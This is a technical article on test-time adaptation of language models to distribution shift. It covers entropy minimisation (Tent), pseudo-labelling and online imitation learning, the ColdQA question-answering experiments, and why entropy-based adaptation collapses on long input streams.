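# Test-time adaptation to distribution shift in language models: entropy minimisation, self-supervision and multi-source ensembling

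## How a model can learn from test inputs that have no labels

Test-time adaptation changes a trained model, or the way its parts combine, using the inputs it receives once it is in use. These inputs have no labels (correct answers), so the training signal has to come from the inputs themselves or from the model's own predictions. Researchers developed the technique on image classifiers around 2019 and 2020. In language models, it is meant to recover accuracy lost when the text a model receives differs from its training text.

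Distribution shift is a difference between the source distribution p_S(x, y) over inputs x and labels y, which the training data follow, and the target distribution p_T(x, y), which the data in use follow. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, distinguish two pure cases. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, p_S(x) ≠ p_T(x), but the relationship between input and label stays the same, p_S(y|x) = p_T(y|x). Under label shift, the frequency of the labels changes, p_S(y) ≠ p_T(y), but the inputs that belong to each label look the same as before. This happens, for example, when fraud becomes more common but does not change in kind. Real shifts often mix the two. Researchers have studied covariate shift the most, and a misspelt question is a good example of it, because the misspelling makes the input unusual without changing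 the right answer.

### Shifted text

Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, tested five language models on questions altered to imitate typing errors and casual speech. The models solved 71.8% of the unaltered questions in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Typing errors from hitting neighbouring keys lowered accuracy by 4.2 percentage points on average, and rewording the questions as casual speech lowered it by 5.7. Typing errors in up to about 12% of the words had almost no effect, but errors in every word lowered GSM8K accuracy by as much as 30 to 40 points. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) found that ordinary typos in French lowered the scores of six models by a similar amount, between 0.89 and 4.02 points.

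Speech recognition can garble a question before it reaches the model. In *NoiseQA* (2021), Google's recogniser had a word error rate of 31% when three annotators read questions aloud and 17% when a synthetic voice read them, so tests on synthetic speech understate the problem.

Dialect can cause a distribution shift even when the text contains no errors. In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) used grammar rules to rewrite thousands of test questions in dialect, with changes such as "She is always studying" to "She always be studying". On yes-or-no questions, Singaporean English reduced Mistral 7B's accuracy from 85.4% to 79.8% and GPT-4o-mini's from 87.7% to 84.6%. They also measured perplexity, the exponential of a model's average negative log-probability per token (a word or a piece of one). A perplexity of 20 corresponds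 to a choice among 20 equally likely tokens at each step. Dialect raised perplexity. Singaporean English raised it the most and also lowered accuracy the most overall.

The remaining common case is a new subject domain or language. In *Robust Question Answering against Distribution Shifts with Test-Time Adaptation*, Ye, Ding and colleagues (2023) trained a model on SQuAD, whose questions are about Wikipedia passages, then tested it on news, trivia and web-search material, other languages, and noisy questions.

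Most of these losses are only a few points, so an adaptation method can cancel out its gains by introducing even small errors.

### Neighbouring techniques

Other techniques address the same problem with different data, or at a different time.

| Approach | What it uses | When the weights change |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Labelled examples from the target domain | Before use |
| Unsupervised domain adaptation | Labelled source data and unlabelled target data | Before use |
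| Robustness tuning | Labelled source data only | Before use |
| Prompting | Instructions or examples in the input | Never |
| Test-time adaptation | A trained model and unlabelled test inputs | During use |

Domain adaptation can compare source and target data directly, but someone has to know the target domain in advance and collect text from it. Robustness tuning makes the model more robust in general, without a particular target, for instance by training it on deliberately perturbed inputs. However, Hu and colleagues report that lightweight training did not remove the performance losses from noisy input. Test-time adaptation requires neither a forecast of the shift nor the source data, which a model's owner may be unwilling to release. An operator can also apply it on top of robustness tuning.

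Prompting and longer reasoning before the answer change the computation for one reply but leave the model's weights unchanged. This is sometimes enough. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, a reasoning budget recovered almost all the accuracy lost to typing errors, though it did not help with questions in spoken style. Test-time augmentation, which shares the abbreviation TTA with test-time adaptation, also leaves the model unchanged and averages its predictions over altered copies of the input.

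### Two origins in image recognition

In *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) got their training signal from a self-supervised task, one whose targets come from the input itself. They rotated each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and had the network predict the angle. The program that rotates the image supplies the correct angle, so nobody has to label anything.

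The network has a shared encoder (θ_e) that extracts features and two branches that use them. One branch (θ_m) classifies the object, and the other (θ_s) predicts the image's rotation. Training minimises the sum of the two losses, l_m(x, y; θ_m, θ_e) + l_s(x; θ_s, θ_e), on labelled images. For each test image, the procedure makes randomly cropped and flipped copies, takes ten gradient steps on the rotation loss l_s to adjust the encoder, and classifies the image with the adjusted encoder and the original classification branch. It then discards the adjustment.

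One test used CIFAR-10.1, a re-collected version of a standard image test set on which ordinary classifiers make about twice as many errors as on the original. A plain network had an error of 17.4%. Training on both tasks reduced this to 16.7%, and the test-time steps reduced it to 15.9%, so nearly half of the gain came from the extra task in training rather than from adaptation. In a test on video frames, images of aeroplanes did not benefit at all, because a self-supervised task that is trivial or unanswerable teaches the encoder nothing useful. Many of these images had black margins that revealed the rotation, and an aeroplane in an empty sky looks plausible at any angle.

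The method also requires a network that has had a rotation branch from the start. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) removes that requirement. It adapts an existing classifier by minimising the entropy of its predictions, a measure of how spread out the predicted probabilities are. Low entropy means a confident prediction, so minimising entropy makes the classifier's predictions on the test inputs more confident.

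Tent adapts a model's normalisation layers, which centre and rescale each feature, x̄ = (x − μ)/σ, and then apply a learned scale and shift, x′ = γx̄ + β. For each batch of test images, Tent recomputes μ and σ from the batch, predicts, and then takes one gradient step on γ and β to lower the entropy of the predictions. γ and β make up less than 1% of the weights, and the rest stay frozen. Because the step comes after the prediction, it affects only the next batch.

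On ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, Tent had an error rate of 44.0%. Recomputing μ and σ without the entropy step gave 49.9%, and a network trained on adversarial noise had 50.2%. But on a harder shift, from handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, Tent raised the error rate from 71.3% to 79.8%, as it was reinforcing the predictions of a source model that was already wrong about seven times in ten.

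### What an entropy step does

A classifier turns scores z_k, called logits, into probabilities p_k by the softmax function, p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j). The entropy of the prediction is

H = −Σ_k p_k log p_k.

It is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of classes, when all are equal. The softmax has the derivative ∂p_j/∂z_k = p_j(δ_jk − p_k), where δ_jk is 1 for j = k and 0 otherwise. Inserting this into the derivative of H gives

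dH/dz_k = −p_k(log p_k + H).

For two classes with probabilities p = (0.6, 0.4), the entropy H is 0.673 and its gradient with respect to the logits is (−0.097, +0.097). A descent step of size 1 adds 0.097 to the first logit and subtracts 0.097 from the second, which raises the leading probability from 0.6 to about 0.646. This calculation doesn't use the correct label. The log loss (the negative log-probability of the correct class) falls from 0.511 to 0.437 if the first class is correct, and rises from 0.916 to 1.038 if the second is.

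Suppose the 60% figure is accurate, so that the first class is correct in 60% of such cases. The step then raises the average loss slightly, from 0.673 to 0.677, so it is useless for an isolated prediction with accurate probabilities. It also cannot change the answer, because it always raises the leading class's score the most.

Any gain in accuracy has to come through parameters that many inputs share, which is why Wang and colleagues optimise over batches. In a small example with two classes, the first logit exceeds the second by 1.5 for two inputs and falls short of it by 0.2 for a third. The only adjustable parameter is a number b that is added to all three differences. The two confident predictions outweigh the doubtful one, so two gradient-descent steps of size 1 on the mean entropy raise b from 0 to about 0.28. The third input's probability for the first class rises from 0.45 to 0.52,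 which changes its predicted class from the second to the first.

The change in b helps if the distribution shift had lowered all three differences by a similar amount, because it undoes part of that effect. If the third input actually belongs to the second class, the method has made an error worse, and more steps in the same direction lead towards collapse, in which a model becomes confident while its predictions turn constant, degenerate or wrong. Entropy minimisation therefore relies on confident predictions being right more often than uncertain ones. Wang and colleagues checked this on corrupted images and found that error was lower when entropy was lower. The failure on house numbers suggests that this relation may be too weak to help.

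### Why an unlabelled input should carry any information

Standard theory suggests that none of this should work. Zhou and Levine (2021), in *Training on Test Data with Bayesian Adaptation for Covariate Shift*, start from the usual Bayesian model of supervised learning, in which one set of parameters φ generates the inputs and an independent set θ generates labels for given inputs. After training on n labelled pairs, the distribution over θ is

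p(θ | data) ∝ p(θ) Π_i p(y_i | x_i, θ).

An input without a label contributes to the likelihood the sum of p(y | x, θ) over all possible labels y. That sum equals 1 for every θ, so unlabelled inputs don't change the distribution over θ, however many arrive.

Every adaptation method therefore needs an added assumption that ties inputs to labels. Zhou and Levine assume that the inputs in use mostly have one unambiguous label. In their model this favours parameters θ under which the test inputs get low-entropy predictions. With q(θ) as an approximation to what training established, m test inputs x̃_j and a weight α, the quantity to maximise becomes

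log q(θ) − (α/m) Σ_j H(Y | x̃_j, θ).

The first term penalises departures from the training result, and the second is entropy minimisation. Tent has no such penalty and limits the damage by adjusting few parameters. *A Probabilistic Framework for Lifelong Test-Time Adaptation* (2022) extends the same construction to a model that must handle a succession of target domains.

The assumption is reasonable for a classifier that sorts pictures into cars and bicycles, but much less so for a language model, because several next words in a sentence may be equally good, and the correct prediction then spreads probability among them.

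Put another way, classes form separate clusters, so the boundary between two classes should run through a region with few inputs. *MEMO* (Zhang, Levine and Finn, 2021) uses this idea to justify making predictions confident. Inputs near the boundary get uncertain predictions, so making predictions confident moves the boundary away from where inputs are dense. *Adapting on the fly to test time distribution shift* (Zhang, 2020) gives an example from handwriting. A character could be a "2" with a loop or an "a", but the same person's other 2s have no loop, so "a" is the better reading. This inference needs no label, but it assumes that people write their 2s consistently.

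Self-supervised adaptation assumes that the auxiliary task and the main task depend on the same features, and in the same direction. Sun and colleagues expressed this mathematically. A small gradient step of size η on the auxiliary loss l_s changes the main loss l_m by roughly −η⟨∇l_m, ∇l_s⟩, so the main loss falls when the inner product of the two gradients is positive. They proved that a suitably small step then helps if the losses are smooth and convex. Neural network losses do not meet these conditions, but Sun and colleagues also tested the idea on 75 sets of corrupted images. The correlation between the inner product and the improvement in test error was 0.93 when the model was reset after each image and 0.89 when it was not. This strongly supports the explanation, but the inner product is of limited use to an operator because computing the gradient of the main loss requires the missing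 labels.

### Online, offline and episodic adaptation

Methods also differ in how long an update lasts. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, He and Tan, 2023) organises the whole field by this difference, though it uses other terms.

- Online adaptation works along a stream of inputs, updates as they arrive and keeps the changes. The answer to the thousandth input can draw on the 999 before it.
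- Offline adaptation updates on the entire test set, possibly several times over, before it gives any final answer. Even the answer to the first input draws on the last.
- Episodic adaptation updates for one input or one small batch, answers, and restores the source model, the trained model as it stood before any adaptation.

The same loss function can be used whether the model is reset after each input or keeps its updates. The standard method of Sun and colleagues is episodic, so it takes ten gradient steps on each image and then restores the original parameters. Their online version takes one step per image, starting from the parameters reached on the previous image. Minimising the entropy of a single prediction can only make the model more confident in the answer it already gives. Zhang and colleagues therefore alter the test image in several ways, average the predicted distributions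 and minimise the entropy of the average, which is low only if the model confidently gives the same answer for the altered copies.

Scores from different protocols are not comparable, because the methods have different amounts of information to use. Zhang and colleagues ran both episodic and online Tent on ImageNet-C with the same network. The error score was 76.7 without adaptation, 64.7 with episodic Tent and 54.4 with online Tent. Their own method scored 69.9. As they point out, it had only a single image to work with, whereas Tent had batches of 64 and, in the online case, everything it had retained from earlier batches.

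There is also no fixed conversion between online and offline results. In the original Tent experiments, offline adaptation had a slightly lower error than online adaptation (42.3% against 44.0%). *Back to the Source* (2022) tested a variant of Tent, with an added term for diverse predictions, on a stream of images in random order. The network ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 18.7% without adaptation, 22.6% online and 7.6% offline. Swin-T, a newer design, did better offline (43.3%) than online (41.0%). When the images came sorted by class, online accuracy was 0.4% for ResNet-50 and 2.3% for Swin-T. Many published evaluations shuffle the test set, but inputs from real users do not arrive shuffled.

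Results also depend on how the evaluation is run. The online methods that Ye and colleagues compare return an answer before updating, whereas Sun and colleagues update the model first, so an image influences its own classification. When the experiments in *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints* (2023) accounted for each method's computing time on the stream, some slower methods did less well relative to faster ones. Many comparisons also tune learning rates and other settings using test labels, which deployed systems don't have. According to *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (2024), the ranking of methods changes when settings are tuned without these labels.

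### Signals and parameters in language models

A language model is already trained on a self-supervised task, predicting the next token or a hidden one. This task works on any text, including the test input or documents related to it, so the model needs no added branch for a task such as rotation prediction. Test-time training on text usually means lowering this prediction loss, which is equivalent to lowering perplexity. "Test-time training" also refers to certain long-context architectures that store the context in rapidly changing weights, but these serve as memory, not as a remedy for distribution shift.

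A model can also train on pseudo-labels, which are its own predictions treated as correct answers. This resembles entropy minimisation but changes uncertain predictions more. For p = (0.6, 0.4), the gradient of the pseudo-label loss in the logits is (−0.4, +0.4), about four times that of the entropy, and one step of size 1 raises the leading probability to 0.77 instead of 0.646. As a prediction approaches a tie, the entropy gradient approaches zero while the pseudo-label gradient approaches 0.5 in magnitude, even though the label is then little more than a guess. Liang and colleagues note that most offline methods therefore keep only the pseudo-labels that pass a reliability test.

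Language models usually have only some of the parts that Tent updates. They normalise each token's features separately, so they have no batch statistics to recompute, only scale and sometimes shift parameters to adjust. A common alternative is to train an adapter, a small module inserted into a frozen pretrained model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a weight matrix W and trains a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the correction has rank 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.4% as many. Removing the correction resets the model. However, as Niu and colleagues observe, adaptation can only move the weights within the small space the correction spans, which may not contain the change needed for a large distribution shift.

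## Question answering under noise, new languages and new domains: the ColdQA experiments

Ye and colleagues brought these methods from images to question answering. They assembled a benchmark, ColdQA, and compared three adaptation methods on it. The task is extractive, meaning that the model receives a question and a passage and marks the words in the passage that answer the question. It outputs two probability distributions over the passage's tokens, one for the start of the answer and one for its end. This makes the task a pair of classification problems, so losses from image classification can be used almost unchanged. Each method computes a separate loss for each position and averages the two.

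The source models are the base and large versions of XLM-R, a multilingual language model from 2020. Ye and colleagues trained both on 87,599 English questions from SQuAD and tested them on data with three kinds of shift.

| Shift | Test sets | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted questions | NoiseQA, synthetic and natural, with three kinds of noise in each | 1,190 per kind |
| Other languages | XQuAD (11 languages, including English) | 1,190 per language |
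| | MLQA (7 languages, including English) | 4,517 to 11,590 per language |
| Other domains | HotpotQA, NaturalQA, NewsQA, TriviaQA, SearchQA | 4,212 to 16,980 per set |

*NoiseQA* adds noise to the questions but not the passages. The noise imitates errors from speech recognition, typing and machine translation. In the synthetic keyboard set, each word has a 25% chance of a typo involving a neighbouring key. For the natural keyboard set, three people retyped the questions without seeing what they typed. Speech recognition errors can change a question's meaning. For example, Google's recogniser turned "Panthers defense players" into "Santa's defense players".

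The domain sets come from a 2019 competition, for which Fisch, Talmor and colleagues (*MRQA 2019 Shared Task*, 2019) converted them to a common format where the answer always appears in the passage. NewsQA uses CNN articles, NaturalQA uses real Google queries, and HotpotQA has questions that require combining information from two Wikipedia paragraphs. TriviaQA and SearchQA pair quiz questions with text from web searches. Their passages are long, averaging 749 tokens in SearchQA compared with 137 in SQuAD.

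The main score is exact match, the share of answers identical to the reference answer. A second score, F1, gives partial credit for overlapping words. ColdQA's overall average gives equal weight to synthetic noise, natural noise, XQuAD, MLQA and the five domain sets taken together. The first three are all versions of the same 1,190 questions, so 60% of the average depends on a rather small sample, and one percentage point on a set of that size is about twelve questions.

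### Three losses on the same stream

Adaptation is online. Questions arrive in batches of 8 or 16, and the model answers each batch before taking a gradient step on it. Each step updates all the parameters, whereas the original Tent updated only the scale and shift of the normalisation layers.

With p for the adapting model's probabilities over positions, the three losses are:

- Tent: L = H(p), the entropy of p
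- Pseudo-labelling: L = −log p_y, where y is the position with the highest p
- Online imitation learning: L = −log p_ŷ, where ŷ is the position with the highest probability p̂ in a second model, the expert

In Tent and pseudo-labelling, the model has only its own predictions to learn from. If an update makes the model worse, the next training signal is worse too, and nothing in the procedure brings it back. Ye and colleagues designed online imitation learning to prevent this. The adapting model, or learner, copies the answers of an expert that changes slowly. Both start as copies of the source model, and after each step of the learner the expert moves a little towards it:

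θ_expert ← α θ_expert + (1 − α) θ_learner.

With α = 1, the expert remains the source model. With α = 0.99, the other value in the main experiments, the share of the original weights in this average halves about every 69 steps, so on a long stream the expert becomes a smoothed, delayed copy of the learner. It can therefore drift, though slowly, because the learning rate is only 10⁻⁶.

The expert also makes mistakes under distribution shift, so a filter discards labels with a high loss. At a threshold of 0.5, the method uses a label only if −log p_ŷ < 0.5, so the learner must give the expert's answer a probability above about 61%. The filter mattered most for the large model on natural speech noise, where exact match was 62.10 with it and 47.98 without. It made almost no difference for keyboard and translation noise. Ye and colleagues used it on NoiseQA, XQuAD and NaturalQA and switched it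 off elsewhere.

A memory bank keeps the last K batches. When a new batch arrives, the learner takes one gradient step on each batch in the bank, so each batch is used in up to K updates. On NoiseQA, with K = 5 and batches of 8, a pass through 1,190 questions takes more than 700 steps.

The last component is a correction for model bias, by which Ye and colleagues mean habits that the expert acquired from the source data. They assume a causal graph in which the input affects the output directly and also indirectly, through this bias. They take the difference p − p̂ as a measure of the indirect effect and add it to the learner's probabilities during training, so that the loss for a label that passes the filter becomes

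L = −log(p_ŷ + (p_ŷ − p̂_ŷ)).

When answering, the method leaves out the extra term and uses p alone. The extra term is meant to absorb the bias, leaving the learner with the direct effect.

The formula also changes the derivative of the loss with respect to p_ŷ from −1/p_ŷ to −2/(2p_ŷ − p̂_ŷ). This is twice as large when the two models agree, and three times as large when the learner gives the label a probability of 0.6 and the expert gives it 0.8. The correction therefore pulls the learner harder towards the expert's answers, especially where the learner is less confident than the expert. Without the correction, average exact match on the base model fell from 57.06 to 56.68. Some of this small effect could come from the stronger pull rather than from the removal of bias.

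The formal goal of imitation learning is low regret, meaning that the learner's total loss over the stream should be close to that of the best single model in hindsight. But the loss measures agreement with the expert, so low regret does not guarantee correct answers.

### Robust training as the alternative

An operator could instead make the model more robust before use. The strongest such method in the comparison was xTune, from *Consistency Regularization for Cross-Lingual Fine-Tuning* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2021). It alters the training examples by splitting words into different tokens, adding random noise to the input vectors, swapping words for dictionary translations, or translating whole texts by machine. The first training stage adds a penalty to the ordinary loss when the model's predictions for the original and altered examples diverge. The second stage also trains on the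 altered examples and penalises departures from the frozen first-stage model. In extractive question answering, an alteration can change the number of tokens, so the first penalty compares only the positions that stayed the same.

xTune had a slight advantage in the language tests. Zheng and colleagues tuned its settings on labelled development data from MLQA, which they also used to choose the settings for XQuAD, and Ye and colleagues adopted their defaults.

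The following table gives exact match in percent. The last five columns break down the average for the large model.

| Method | Base, average | Large, average | Synthetic noise | Natural noise | XQuAD | MLQA | Domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 55.11 | 58.58 | 65.55 | 64.17 | 63.15 | 53.87 | 46.18 |
| Tent | 56.24 | 54.56 | 52.91 | 54.29 | 63.22 | 52.72 | 49.65 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 56.45 | 61.80 | 71.26 | 69.32 | 64.05 | 54.27 | 50.12 |
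| Online imitation | 57.06 | 62.04 | 71.57 | 70.11 | 64.19 | 54.41 | 49.93 |
| xTune | 58.54 | 61.51 | 70.11 | 67.20 | 65.00 | 56.30 | 48.94 |
| xTune + pseudo-labelling | 58.86 | 63.73 | 76.01 | 73.83 | 65.74 | 55.78 | 47.29 |
| xTune + online imitation | 59.63 | 64.57 | 76.13 | 73.69 | 65.83 | 56.24 | 51.00 |

On the base model, xTune gained more than any adaptation method. On the large model, imitation learning gained slightly more than xTune (3.5 points against 2.9), and combining them gained 6.0 points, nearly the sum of the two. A plausible reason, in line with what Ye and colleagues suggest, is that adaptation depends on the accuracy of the source model's answers, and xTune improves those answers before adaptation begins.

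Adversarial training, which trains a model on worst-case perturbations of its inputs, helped much less. Four versions scored between 57.72 and 58.80 on the large model, compared with 58.58 for ordinary training, although all four had improved accuracy on SQuAD itself.

The gap between imitation learning and pseudo-labelling is small, 0.6 points on the base model and 0.2 on the large one. Most of the base-model gap comes from the domain sets. On the large model, pseudo-labelling has the higher domain average only because of SearchQA. On the other four domain sets, imitation learning averaged 54.3, pseudo-labelling 52.3 and the source model 50.3. The largest gain was on NaturalQA, from 44.38 to 54.49.

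Adaptation helped far more with noise than with new languages, and the errors documented in *NoiseQA* suggest why. Speech recognisers leave out punctuation, and removing only the punctuation from clean questions lowered the F1 of BERT, an older language model, by 5.1 points. This kind of shift affects every question in the same way, so an update to shared parameters can undo part of it. In a sample of 50 questions that BERT got wrong only after speech recognition, 14% differed from the original only in punctuation. In 28% the recogniser had produced a meaningless question, and in 10% it had lost a name, which no change to the weights can restore.

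Some of the gain on noisy questions probably also came from more accurate answer boundaries. On synthetic noise, the unadapted large model had a lower exact match than the base model (65.55 against 66.64) but a higher F1 (79.91 against 78.67). It seems to have found the right part of the text more often but matched the answer's exact boundaries less often. Imitation learning then raised its exact match by 6.0 points and its F1 by 4.0. On MLQA, Tent and pseudo-labelling raised the base model's exact match by about half a point but slightly lowered its F1, so whether a method appears to help can depend on which score is used.

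### The failures

Tent lowered the large model's exact-match score on synthetic noise from 65.55 to 52.91. Pseudo-labelling, with the same learning rate, batch size and memory, raised it to 71.26. Tent did improve the base model, to 68.02. The failure must therefore come from how Tent's loss acts on the large model, since neither the noise nor the step size alone can explain it.

Ye and colleagues report the drop without explaining it, and the averages don't show how the runs failed. The 52.91 is a mean over nine runs, three random seeds for each of three kinds of noise. All nine could have got somewhat worse, or two could have collapsed to zero while the other seven reached 68. The second possibility would fit the results of imitation learning without its filter, where the harm came only from speech noise. Scores for each run, or accuracy along the stream, would show which happened.

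Su, Ji and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison on the same data with different settings in *Beware of Model Collapse!*, and the pattern reversed. With only the normalisation layers updated, at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, Tent raised the large model's score on synthetic noise from 65.55 to 70.07 but lowered its score on the domain sets from 46.17 to 27.65. In the experiments of Ye and colleagues, Tent updated all parameters at a learning rate of 10⁻⁷ and gained 3.5 points on the same domain sets. Whether Tent works on a given shift thus depends heavily on which weights it updates and how much it changes them, but the two studies differ in both respects, so comparing them doesn't show which matters more.

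SearchQA produced the widest swings. All scores in this table are for the large model.

| Method on SearchQA | From ordinary training | After xTune |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 29.56 | 32.92 |
| Tent | 41.61 | not tested |
| Pseudo-labelling | 41.26 | 18.33 |
| Online imitation | 32.54 | 33.74 |

With identical settings, pseudo-labelling improved one starting model by almost 12 points and worsened the other by more than 14. The model that got worse was initially the more accurate one, so low initial accuracy can't have caused the drop.

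The length of the passages probably contributes to Tent's failure on NaturalQA. Preprocessing splits passages that exceed the model's input limit into overlapping windows, many of which contain no answer. For these windows, the correct output is a special position that means "no answer here". Su and colleagues found that the model already predicted this position more often than any other before adaptation, and that Tent made it even more common, until nearly all answers were wrong.

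The same drift could explain both the gain and the loss. The final answer is the highest-scoring one across all windows of a passage. If a model trained on short SQuAD passages marks spurious answers in windows that don't contain the answer, some drift towards "no answer" removes these mistakes and raises accuracy. Further drift also suppresses correct answers. The xTune model may have started closer to the point where this happens, or moved towards it faster. Neither study tests this explanation, but a simple test would be to count "no answer" outputs over the stream for both starting models.

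There is some indirect support for the idea that the 12-point gain was mostly an adjustment to long passages. *Multi-Source Test-Time Adaptation as Dueling Bandits for Extractive Question Answering* (Ye, Xie and Ng, 2023) simulated users who told the model whether each answer was right, and had it learn only from the right ones. Adaptation still rarely succeeded on SearchQA or TriviaQA. However, the starting models came from the other domain sets, so a model for SearchQA could already have trained on TriviaQA's long web passages. Under this explanation, such a model would have had little left to gain.

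Imitation learning changed scores little on SearchQA. With α = 1, its labels always came from the unchanged source model, so changes in the learner, good or bad, could not affect them. In pseudo-labelling, changes in the learner do affect the labels, and the changes compound. Keeping the source model frozen therefore prevented a 14-point loss but also ruled out a 12-point gain.

Few results cover models that generate their answers instead of marking them in the passage. Su and colleagues trained BLOOM-1.7b, a generative model, on SQuAD and adapted it with Tent. Exact match rose from 48.77 to 49.08 on synthetic noise and from 48.12 to 48.85 on natural noise.

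### Learning rate, memory and a change of language

Ye and colleagues tested twelve combinations of settings on the base model after xTune, with learning rates from 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ and a memory of one, three or five batches. Imitation learning with α at 0.99 or 1 improved exact match across the range, while pseudo-labelling was less stable. A larger memory helped at moderate learning rates and hurt at high ones, as expected, because it means more steps on the same data.

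When Su and colleagues raised the learning rate on XQuAD, Tent's accuracy dropped soon after its peak. Imitation learning tolerated higher rates before its accuracy also fell quickly. On NaturalQA, they tried Tent on the base model with three optimisers and learning rates between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, and every combination lowered accuracy. Very small steps had almost no effect.

The problem persists in newer and larger models. In *Unsupervised Layer-Wise Dynamic Test Time Adaptation for LLMs*, Xu, Chen and Yin (2026) adapt a language model to one prompt at a time and find that a fixed, hand-picked learning rate can make its output worse. They instead learn how large the step should be for each layer and each stage of the adaptation.

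In another experiment, Ye and colleagues adapted the base model, already trained with xTune, to one MLQA language after another, from Spanish through to Hindi, without resetting it between languages. Pseudo-labelling often scored below the unadapted model, especially towards the end of the sequence. Imitation learning, with α = 0.999, scored above the unadapted model on nearly every language.

This is closer to real use than a separate run for each test set, but the questions still arrived in single-language blocks of several thousand. A public service would receive questions in a mix of languages, along with typing errors and new topics. The experiments also don't test whether the adapted model could still answer ordinary SQuAD questions afterwards, and they cover only online adaptation.

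### Choosing settings without labels

Developers usually choose a learning rate by its accuracy on labelled validation data. They can't do this without labels, and choosing the rate with the lowest entropy loss instead tends to select a collapsed model, because such a model's entropy can be close to zero.

*Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* measured how Tent's accuracy on corrupted images depends on the way its settings are chosen. The unadapted classifier had an accuracy of 53.55%. Tent reached 60.16% with settings chosen using the test labels, but only 5.32% with settings chosen to give the lowest entropy. Choosing the settings under which predictions changed least when the images were perturbed gave 59.56%, and choosing them using labels for just 100 test images gave 59.17%. The perturbation criterion was unreliable for other adaptation methods and on harder streams.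 A small labelled sample worked more consistently, but it requires labelling test data.

The ColdQA results also depend on choices of this kind. Ye and colleagues write that they did not search for the best settings for imitation learning, but they used different memory sizes, values of α and filter thresholds for different test sets. They also turned the filter on for three sets where leaving it off worked less well. For Tent and pseudo-labelling on the domain sets, they cut the learning rate to a tenth after the original rate gave poor results. This made the comparison fairer to the two older methods, but an operator without labels would not have known that the results were poor.

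Su and colleagues allowed each method only one group of settings per source model, for all test sets. With this limit, imitation learning gained only 0.4 points on the base model (55.33 to 55.74) and 0.8 on the large one (58.69 to 59.53). After xTune, the score fell slightly (58.70 to 58.57), and on the large model's domain sets it fell by 5 points. The original experiments had shown gains of 2 to 3.5 points. Part of the difference may come from Su and colleagues updating fewer parameters and keeping only one batch in memory. Still, their results are probably a better guide to what an operator could expect on an unknown shift.

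### Time and memory

With imitation learning on one A100 graphics processor, the large model took 193 seconds to process 1,190 noisy questions, or about 0.16 seconds per question. It took 6,779 seconds on SearchQA, or 0.4 seconds per question, because the passages are long. The base model took 1,265 seconds on SearchQA.

Su and colleagues compared the methods with plain inference on a smaller processor, an RTX 3090.

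| Large model | Time per sample | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 12.4 ms | 5.9 GB |
| Tent | 26.3 ms | 14.0 GB |
| Online imitation | 66.4 ms | 21.4 GB |

Tent takes roughly twice as long as plain inference, since each batch needs a backward pass as well as a forward one. Imitation learning takes more than five times as long as plain inference and has to keep two models loaded. These figures are for updating only the normalisation layers, with a memory of one batch. With five batches in memory, as on NoiseQA, there are five times as many training steps. Users get their answers before the model updates on their questions, but on a busy server the next batch has to wait until the update finishes.

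## Why adaptation collapses on a long stream, and how to restrain it

The drops measured on ColdQA follow from the entropy loss itself. A model that gives every input the same fully confident answer has zero entropy, the lowest possible value, even if that answer is nearly always wrong. *ZeroSiam* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes two shortcuts that lower entropy without improving predictions. One is to scale up all the logits, which makes the model more confident but changes no answers. The other is to shift every prediction towards one dominant class, which replaces correct answers with wrong ones.

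### From a majority to a constant answer

Even a model that makes no mistakes can take the second shortcut. Suppose 80% of inputs belong to class A and 20% to class B. The logit for A minus the logit for B is 2 on every A input and −2 on every B input, so every answer is correct and has a probability of 0.88. The only adjustable parameter is again a number b added to all the differences.

With gradient steps of size 1 on the mean entropy, b grows because the A inputs outweigh the B inputs. After 28 steps, b passes 2 and every input gets the answer A. By then, the mean entropy has fallen from 0.365 to 0.209, and accuracy from 100% to 80%. The B inputs pull b down until their predicted class changes to A. After that, minimising their entropy reinforces the wrong answer and pushes b further up. Episodic adaptation would reset b to 0 after each batch, but online adaptation carries it into the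 next.

Kang and Guo (2026), in *CAMA*, prove a general version of this for image classifiers that compare pictures with text labels. If every input in a batch has the same leading class k, the average probability of that class satisfies

p̄_k ≥ exp(−L),

where L is the mean entropy of the batch. The reason is that entropy is an average of −log p_j over the classes and so can't be smaller than its smallest term, −log p_k. A mean entropy of 0.5 puts the share of class k at 61% or more, and 0.1 puts it at 90% or more. An entropy step raises the leading logit the most, so class k stays in front while the loss falls.

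In Kang and Guo's setting, the shared bias arises because corruption makes the features of different images more alike. Su and colleagues trace the bias in question answering to the many passage windows that contain no answer. On NaturalQA, the entropy of Tent's predictions approached zero within about 300 batches. They found a similar imbalance in the generative model BLOOM, which favoured frequent tokens before Tent and did so more strongly after it.

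They also tested whether the order of the inputs can cause a collapse. The task was to find names in sentences from RockNER, a test set with deliberately misleading substitutions, where most words are labelled "O" for "not part of a name". Tent raised BERT's F1 from 56.9 to 60.6, but when the sentences richest in "O" came first, F1 with Tent was only 10.7. The unadapted model scored 56.9 in either order, so the 50-point difference between Tent's two scores came from what Tent had learned early in the stream.

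### Early and late phases

In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) ran Tent on an image classifier for 50,000 steps. Accuracy rose and then fell, and when it began to fall depended on the data. They compared the embeddings of the test images (the feature vectors the network computes before classifying) with the average embedding of each class on ordinary images.

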